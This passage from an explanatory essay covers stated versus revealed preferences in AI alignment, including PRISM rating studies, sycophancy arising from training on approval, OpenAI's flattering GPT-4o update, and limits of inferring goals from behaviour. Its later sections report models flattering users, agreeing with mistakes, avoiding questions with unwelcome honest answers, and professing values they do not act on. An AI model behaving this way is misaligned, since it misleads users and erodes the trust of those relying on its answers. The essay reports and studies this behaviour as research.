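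The first figure is probably too high. Chung and colleagues checked the model's accuracy after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. Each check used only about ten pairs of passages, so the best result depends a good deal on luck. A simpler statistical model, whose result was not selected this way, predicted about 62 percent of readers' choices from their other choices. OpenAI's o4-mini language model predicted 61.4 percent of choices whether it was given the survey answers or a profile that another program had written from 90 choices.

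The advantage of choices over survey answers may therefore be small in this study too. Neither kind of data allowed very accurate predictions without the favourable selection. This is unsurprising, since knowing that someone reads crime novels for relaxation is little help in predicting which of two unrelated passages she will prefer.

### Stated priorities and 29,347 ratings

The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, allows a similar comparison for assistants themselves. Participants first rated how important qualities such as creativity and safety were in an AI model. They then had up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the participant's opening question, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, so these ratings had a small consequence.

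Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people, comparing answers to the same question. Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after adjustment for the other features and the model that wrote it. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, while refusals and reminders that the writer was an AI were associated with lower ones.

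Raters may have been right to prefer longer answers. The models were instructed to stay under 50 words, so extra length may often have added useful detail. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual. They might not prefer longer answers from an assistant that already writes several pages.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. They measured each quality from the answer's wording, for example by counting cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, and from how other participants had judged the model that wrote the answer. The last two columns of the table show how many extra rating points a quality earned when a participant placed it one standard deviation higher among their priorities, with standard errors in brackets.

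| Quality | Average stated importance (0–100) | Measured by wording | Measured by others' opinions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | 0.40 (0.31) | 1.50 (0.39) |
| Factual and informative | 89 | −0.36 (0.28) | 0.71 (0.34) |
| Well written | 87 | −0.20 (0.31) | 1.43 (0.34) |
| Safe | 81 | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.27) |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | −0.19 (0.27) | 0.94 (0.28) |
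| Creative | 70 | −0.07 (0.17) | 0.31 (0.30) |
| Reflects my values | 54 | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.29) |

None of the stated priorities clearly predicted ratings in this analysis when responses were judged by their wording, but priorities for helpfulness, good writing, safety and presenting several viewpoints did when responses were judged by other people's opinions. On that second measure, the evidence for factuality was weaker, and priorities for creativity and personal values had no detectable effect.

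A researcher who used only the wording might conclude that people don't know what they want, when the problem could be a poor measure. For example, the number of cautionary phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe participants thought it was. But even the links in the last column are modest, averaging 0.85 points, far less than the effect of length. Models that people rated highly on one quality tended to score highly on the others, although stated priorities still predicted ratings after the researchers removed the effect of this general impression.

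As in the research on attitudes, specific statements were better predictors than general ones. Participants' comments about length predicted their later ratings better than their general priorities did. They could comment after each conversation, and those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings, while those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. A question on a settings page about how long answers should be might therefore be more informative than one about how much the user values helpfulness.

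### What personal information adds

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which answer someone will prefer. A basic model that ignored differences between people put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order. Adding people's stated priorities did not improve its predictions, and adding demographic details lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points. A more flexible model, also without personal information, was 1.11 points more accurate than the basic one.

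The weight people gave to length varied. The researchers estimated that, in standardised units, it averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to identify who those people were. Estimates from one half of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated with estimates from the other half.

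*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized training directly. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a written profile of the user. The third was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the fourth also had a component that adjusted it to each person's own past ratings.

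| Assistant | Picked after the first answer | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Stated weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| With written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Also adjusted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings, and the individual adjustment added only about 1.5 rating points. The written profile made the assistant less popular, largely because it led to shorter answers. That result comes from small models and simple profiles, so it doesn't show that written profiles would harm the much stronger assistants now in use. The profiles were not obviously out of date, since 92 percent of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote in 2023 still described them.

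Even judgements made minutes apart were inconsistent. When participants both scored and ranked the four assistants after a conversation, the two methods gave the same favourite only 69 percent of the time. The assistant people spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only 30 to 39 percent of cases, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. Some of these actions may reveal little about preference. For example, people may write more to an assistant because it has misunderstood them.

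The prices in the table come from asking participants to state the highest price they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. Nobody had to pay, and Kirk and colleagues call for future studies with real stakes. As in the oil-spill surveys, a uniform overstatement would inflate the dollar amounts without changing their order. Neither this experiment nor the analysis of the original PRISM ratings can measure such a bias, because neither includes a matching choice with real money.

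### Learning to flatter

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. In the PRISM-X experiment, another language model scored sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the assistants trained on ratings scored half a point higher than the other two. Participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Specific, detailed answers had a stronger effect on ratings than sycophancy did, so people were not rewarding flattery alone.

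Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the untrained assistant agrees with her 20 percent of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 60 percent of comparisons, which gives agreement a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in the reward model's scores. In the idealised model that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × 0.41), where β is the strength of the training:

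| Strength of training (β) | Assistant agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |

The outcome depends on whether raters prefer agreement or corrections. If they had preferred corrections by the same margin, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 3 percent.

Shapira and colleagues took many prompts in which a user made a factual error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers had an assistant write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on these prompts and decreased on the others. People thus seem to prefer corrections in most cases, but training an assistant on their approval can still make it worse on a large minority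 of questions.

OpenAI saw a failure of this kind in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

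Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. But a small trial suggested that users liked the model, and OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it changed several things at once and did not publish a test separating their effects, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data.

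Approval can also conflict with what is good for the user or for other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, but they were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. However, participants only said whether they would use the model again or try to repair the conflict, and their behaviour could differ from what they said.

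An experiment with real stakes found less demand for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some first consulted an ordinary AI model, and others consulted a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though this difference was marginally significant. Their answer about using it again could determine which model they got.

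The two experiments compared different levels of flattery. The ordinary model that Conlon and Schwardmann used already favoured arguments for whatever the user was inclined to do, so people may like that much agreement without wanting more. Even so, people with opposite inclinations who consulted it made more similar decisions than those who had no AI advice. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had expected the model to push people's decisions further apart.

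## What a model learns from statements, from behaviour and from both

Transport planners had to combine data on what people say and what people do long before AI developers did. A planner who wants to know how many drivers would switch to a better train has records of past journeys, which don't include that train, and drivers' survey answers, which don't commit them to taking it. Economists handle this by writing one equation for each kind of data.

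Suppose a person gives every option a score and picks the option with the highest one:

Score in a survey = s(bx + pz) + noise

Score in real life = r(bx + qc) + noise

Here x is something she values, such as fair pay for coffee growers, and b is the weight she gives it. Both equations contain bx on the assumption that she values the same things in both situations. In the survey, z is how good an option sounds, with weight p. In real life, c is convenience or habit, with weight q. The noise covers everything else, including carelessness, and is equally large in both equations, so the multipliers s and r set how consistent her answers and her actions are. The larger the multiplier, the less often noise changes the outcome.

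Suppose she is comparing fair trade coffee with her usual brand. The fair trade coffee is 1 point better on x, sounds 1 point better, and is 1 point less convenient because she has to look for it. Let b = 1, p = 1, q = 1.5 and s = r = 1. In the survey, the fair trade coffee leads by 2 points (1 + 1), which the formula for turning reward-model scores into probabilities converts to an 88 percent chance that she picks it. In the shop, it trails by half a point (1 − 1.5), and the chance falls to 38 percent. If she answered the survey less carefully, so that s fell to 0.5, the survey lead would shrink to 1 point and she would pick the coffee 73 percent of the time.

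### What one source cannot separate

A researcher who has only the survey can't tell whether the lead of 2 points comes from a shopper who cares about growers and also likes to sound good (b = 1, p = 1) or from one who only likes to sound good (b = 0, p = 2). The half-point deficit in the shop's records likewise fits both a shopper who cares about growers but has a strong habit (b = 1, q = 1.5) and one who doesn't care and has a weak habit (b = 0, q = 0.5). The difference matters if the shop moves the fair trade coffee next to her usual brand, because the shopper who cares about growers would then buy it 73 percent of the time and the one who doesn't would buy it half the time.

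Because s multiplies b, a weak preference reported carefully looks the same as a strong one reported carelessly. Willingness to pay is unaffected because it is a ratio, so s cancels out. If a model gives fair pay 2 points and subtracts half a point per dollar, the person's willingness to pay for it is $4. Doubling s doubles both numbers and leaves the $4 unchanged.

Collecting both kinds of data does not automatically solve the problem, because the two totals, 2 and −0.5, fit b = 1 and b = 0 equally well. To separate the terms, the researcher needs survey options that sound equally good but differ in growers' pay, or shops that sometimes put the fair trade coffee within easy reach.

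### Estimating both together

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a method for estimating the two equations jointly in 1990. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied it to a Japanese rail route in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. The method finds the weights that make the combined survey answers and real journeys as probable as possible. Both equations share the same b, but p and q can differ, and so can the multipliers. Only the ratio s/r can be estimated. If the survey weights for cost and travel time are both 1.3 times the behavioural ones, the ratio is 1.3 and the survey answers were simply more consistent. If one weight is three times as large and the other half as large, no single ratio fits, and people's stated trade-offs differ from their actual ones.

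The rail operator had put better carriages on 4 of its 26 daily trains at no extra charge, and they were always full. It wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains. Morikawa and colleagues asked these passengers how they would travel if there were 13 upgraded trains a day, and combined the answers with records of how bus, car and rail passengers had actually travelled.

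For business trips, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 1,500 yen from actual journeys, 400 yen from survey answers and 560 yen from the joint model. All three estimates were imprecise. The published results still suggest that the assumption of a common b was wrong here, because separate models fit the data significantly better than the joint one (p ≈ 0.003). The test somewhat overstates the evidence, since each passenger answered several survey questions. Rail passengers contributed only to the behavioural data, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the passengers in the two datasets.

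For the forecast, Morikawa and colleagues used the behavioural equation and left out the survey's own biases. They predicted that the upgrade would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, or 5 percent. But they could estimate the appeal of the better carriages only from the survey, so they adjusted that term for s/r and added it to the behavioural equation. If bus and car passengers exaggerated how much the carriages would attract them, the forecast is correspondingly too high. The model reproduced existing passenger numbers almost exactly, but only because the researchers had fitted it to do so.

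Joint estimation is therefore best at correcting trade-offs that appear in both kinds of data and weakest for new products, which are a common reason for running a survey. Researchers still use it to study new products. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) combines GPS records with survey scenarios that include e-scooters and shared electric bikes, an option missing from the recorded trips.

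Méango and colleagues drop the assumption that b is the same in both equations. As in their retirement study, they use statements only to sort people into types. A job-seeker who reports a 90 percent chance of taking a job at any wage differs from one who reports 90 percent at a high wage and 10 percent at a low one, even if both exaggerate.

Suppose that half of all workers say they are likely to stop work soon and half say they are not. Among those who fall ill, 80 percent come from the "likely" group. If 60 percent of the ill workers in that group stop work and 20 percent of those in the other group do, then 52 percent of all ill workers stop. That figure overstates the share of workers in general who would stop if they fell ill, because the "likely" group is overrepresented among the ill. Weighting each group by its true share of one half gives 40 percent. The calculation doesn't require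 the stated chances to be accurate, but it assumes that a few survey questions capture every relevant difference between people.

### When a bias changes the ranking

The harm from an overstatement depends on how a system uses the answer. Suppose a shopper says she would pay $20 for a gadget and $30 for an ethically made good.

| | Stated | Both divided by 2 | Divided by 1.2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
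| Gadget | $20 | $10 | $16.70 |
| Ethical good | $30 | $15 | $10 |
| Worth more to her | Ethical good | Ethical good | Gadget |

If she overstates both values by a factor of 2, a system that only recommends one of the two will still choose correctly, but a shop that charges $12 for the gadget will wrongly expect her to buy it. If she overstates the gadget by a factor of 1.2 and the ethical good by a factor of 3, the recommendation will be wrong too. Her stated value for the ethical good is 1.5 times her stated value for the gadget, so the order reverses whenever the ethical good's factor is more than 1.5 times the gadget's. Calibration factors from purchase experiments vary by far more than this, though partly because the experiments used different methods.

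In the two equations, changing s multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, so it cannot reverse their order. The term pz can reverse it, because it adds most to the options that sound best. Similarly, adding a point to a reward model's score for every answer has no effect on training, but adding a point only to flattering answers teaches the assistant to flatter.

A different error arises when some people exaggerate more than others. If one user overstates the value of everything by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1.2, a system can still rank each person's wishes correctly. But if it divides a budget between them by their stated values, the one who exaggerates more will get too much.

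### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

A developer might try to avoid these problems by ignoring statements and inferring people's goals from what they do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never identify the goal. Any act depends on what a person wants and on how they turn wants into acts, and an observer sees neither. Take a man who eats a donut every day:

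| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| To eat donuts | He does what he wants |
| To avoid donuts | He does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He eats a donut whatever he wants |

All three rows predict the same behaviour, and watching him in more situations doesn't show which is right, because each row can be extended to cover whatever he does next. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that if a system assumes nothing about how people decide, then whatever it does on someone's behalf, there is some possible goal for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

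Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this doesn't help either. A program that predicts the man's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that he wants exactly what he does. A sensible account is longer because it must also specify his biases and their strengths. The reversed account, in which he wants to avoid donuts but always acts against that wish, is about as long as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

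Part of this argument is informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper leaves partly to intuition. The claim that every sensible account is longer is a conjecture. But the basic point doesn't depend on that claim, because nobody has found a way to infer goals from behaviour without assuming something about how people decide.

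Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative" for assumptions about what counts as a mistake. One modest example is that people usually get what they want more often than chance would allow. This rules out the possibility that a man always acts against his own wants, but it doesn't settle whether the donut he eats every day is a pleasure or a lapse. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If he says he wants to give up donuts, a system still has to assume something about how much he wants to sound disciplined.

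Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest the stronger assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices that someone thought about for longer. This assumption might well work better than a preference for simplicity, but it is itself normative, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and expected them to be extremely difficult to apply.

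Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that allows for a specific form of weak self-control, in which people divide the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is their impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18. From home, the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the café meal 18/6 = 3, and the person sets out for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 and the café meal, still two steps away, is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in for the donut.

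A system that only counted purchases would infer that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' system also uses her route. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she might have gone to a nearer shop. Someone who knows she finds donuts hard to resist might take a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donut shop, a detour that someone who simply likes donuts less would have little reason to make.

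In one test, a character ate at a donut shop twice and once took the long way round to eat at the café. The system estimated a 0.59 probability that the character preferred the café. A version that did not allow for weak self-control inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 percent thought the character preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from an even split, but it is well short of general agreement that the character preferred the place chosen most often.

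The system's answer depends on treating the undiscounted values, 10 and 18, as what the person really wants. Evans and colleagues checked its inferences against human judgements, so it could at best learn to share the observers' assumptions. The character might also not have known about the nearer shop. People who had no information about the character's knowledge or tastes offered explanations like this more often than weak self-control. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general limit in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. When people discount the future in this way, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their goals to determine the best course of action.

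### Which source has authority

Even perfect estimates of every term in the two equations would not settle which terms a system should act on, because whether pz and qc are distortions or part of what people want is a philosophical question. A shopper who picks fair trade coffee in a survey partly because it sounds good may sincerely want to be someone who buys it. One who takes the nearest coffee saves time, which is a real benefit.

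One argument for deferring to behaviour is that anyone who overrules people's choices may misjudge their interests or have interests of their own. Even Beshears and colleagues, who list many reasons to doubt revealed preferences, would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation" if those were the only options. Sugden (2022) argues in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that the idea of a "true preference" behind people's inconsistent choices has no empirical basis.

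In Sugden's example, someone wins a competition and can take €100 or an even chance of €250. She may gamble if she thinks of both prizes as gains, but refuse if she thinks of the €100 as already hers, because the gamble then means risking a loss. Neither way of thinking is incorrect, so neither choice is the biased one. Standard rational choice theory requires her to be consistent, but it doesn't specify which consistent preferences she should have.

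Sugden accepts that an institution may need consistent figures. A public health service has to divide its budget, and it can reasonably resolve contradictions in what patients say about the value of treatments. But it should present the result as its own judgement about how to spend public money, not as a discovery of what patients really want. The same would apply to a company that gives less weight to impulsive clicks when it ranks a feed.

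Statements are useful when people regret what they do, as with smokers who want to quit. Researchers can also collect statements when there is no behaviour to observe. A diner can say four hours before dinner how many courses she means to eat, while her behaviour shows only what she orders once the food is in front of her. What people say about their choices can also help identify mistakes. Beshears and colleagues cite a study of index funds, which are nearly identical apart from their fees. Investors who had chosen cheap funds were more confident in their choice than those who had chosen expensive ones.

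Beshears and colleagues would also look for behaviour that deserves more trust than average, such as choices people have to make without a default. When a company required new employees to decide about its retirement plan, enrolment was between the rates under the two possible defaults, somewhat closer to the rate under automatic enrolment. Experienced people's behaviour also deserves more trust. Few new credit card holders pay fees because they want to. They pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it the next month.

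For social media, experience is a less reliable guide. A credit card holder who pays late gets a bill, but someone who scrolls for too long gets no comparable signal, and habits grow stronger with repetition. In the equations, years of use may increase qc as well as reduce mistakes. Beshears and colleagues recommend that governments advise people only when several kinds of evidence agree, and leave them alone when the evidence conflicts. An AI assistant can't always follow this rule, because it has to give some answer to a request even when a user's words and habits disagree, though it could ask her about the disagreement.

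Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither statements nor behaviour are basic, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On their account, a person judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other if she can, and then decides. Someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be unable to weigh these values and so have no overall preference, but a survey that forces her to choose will still record one.

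Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that ratings of AI answers usually address a narrow question, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, and not whether it is good for the user's life as a whole. They think learning from such ratings is fine for limited tasks like planning a trip. For a general assistant, they propose that everyone affected negotiate standards for what a good assistant does. A developer could then reject flattery even if users rated it highly.

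This is an attractive answer to the problem of flattery, but it leaves the gap between what people say and what they do, because finding out which standards people accept still requires asking them or watching what they use. People may sincerely endorse an assistant that corrects them and then spend their time with one that agrees with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably give more weight to the endorsement, which means giving authority to a considered kind of statement.

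Preferences also change. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* gives the example of an enthusiastic meat-eater who might come to love salad and despise meat, which no one could tell from what he says or eats today. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking about preferences can itself shape them. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though both figures give the same information. AI systems that talk to someone every day could have much larger effects. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to control how their systems influence what people come to want, and to favour changes that people endorse on reflection. That test again relies on what people say, as does the two-selves model of social media use, which treats the reflective self as always right.

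### Models that imitate people

Some researchers train models to imitate people and set aside the question of what those people really want. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer questions as each person. On a standard social survey, its answers matched the person's own 69 percent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model did about 85 percent as well as they did.

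It did less well in economic games, such as deciding how to split money with a stranger. The correlation between the model's choices and the person's was about 66 percent of the correlation between the person's own choices on the two occasions. The 85 and 66 percent are not strictly comparable, because a model can match many survey answers by guessing the most common one, but the same strategy would produce no correlation in the games. Still, one would expect a weaker result in the games, because an interview covers much the same ground as an opinion survey and may reveal little about how someone behaves when money is involved.

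Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on choices instead. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how they further trained an open language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly all of these experiments. But a model that imitates choices also imitates mistakes, such as the spending of someone who wants to save.

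Tests of "digital twins", models that each imitate one person, suggest that individuals are hard to predict even from a great deal of information. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had answered about 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's responses and their twin's was only about 0.2. More accurate twins would not remove hypothetical bias, because a twin that perfectly reproduced a shopper's survey answers would also reproduce the shopper's claim that they would pay $30 for the ethical good.

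### Whether language models do as they say

Language models may have a similar gap. *Alignment Revisited* tested this with 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and a set of concrete scenarios for each question. If a model endorsed a principle in nine of the ten wordings but followed it in only half the scenarios, its deviation was 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models.

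Some of this deviation may come from differences between the general questions and their scenarios rather than from inconsistency. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model was Peter, an attractive man who earns $80,000, and had to choose which of two women he liked. A model can give one answer about people in general and a different one for Peter without being inconsistent. Another question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios involved sacrificing two.

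Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the scenarios were themselves hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to carry out the one they picked. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings, which implies that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 percent of the time.

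Wang and colleagues did not also ask the models what they would choose if they didn't have to do the work, so their experiments don't measure the gap between stated and actual choices. They cite two studies that did find a gap, including a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that reports a substantial one between the values language models profess and the actions they choose. It is also unclear what would count as real stakes for a language model. A person who chooses the longer of two dull tasks gives up time she could have spent on something else, but nobody knows whether a model gives up anything by sorting 160 words instead of 80.
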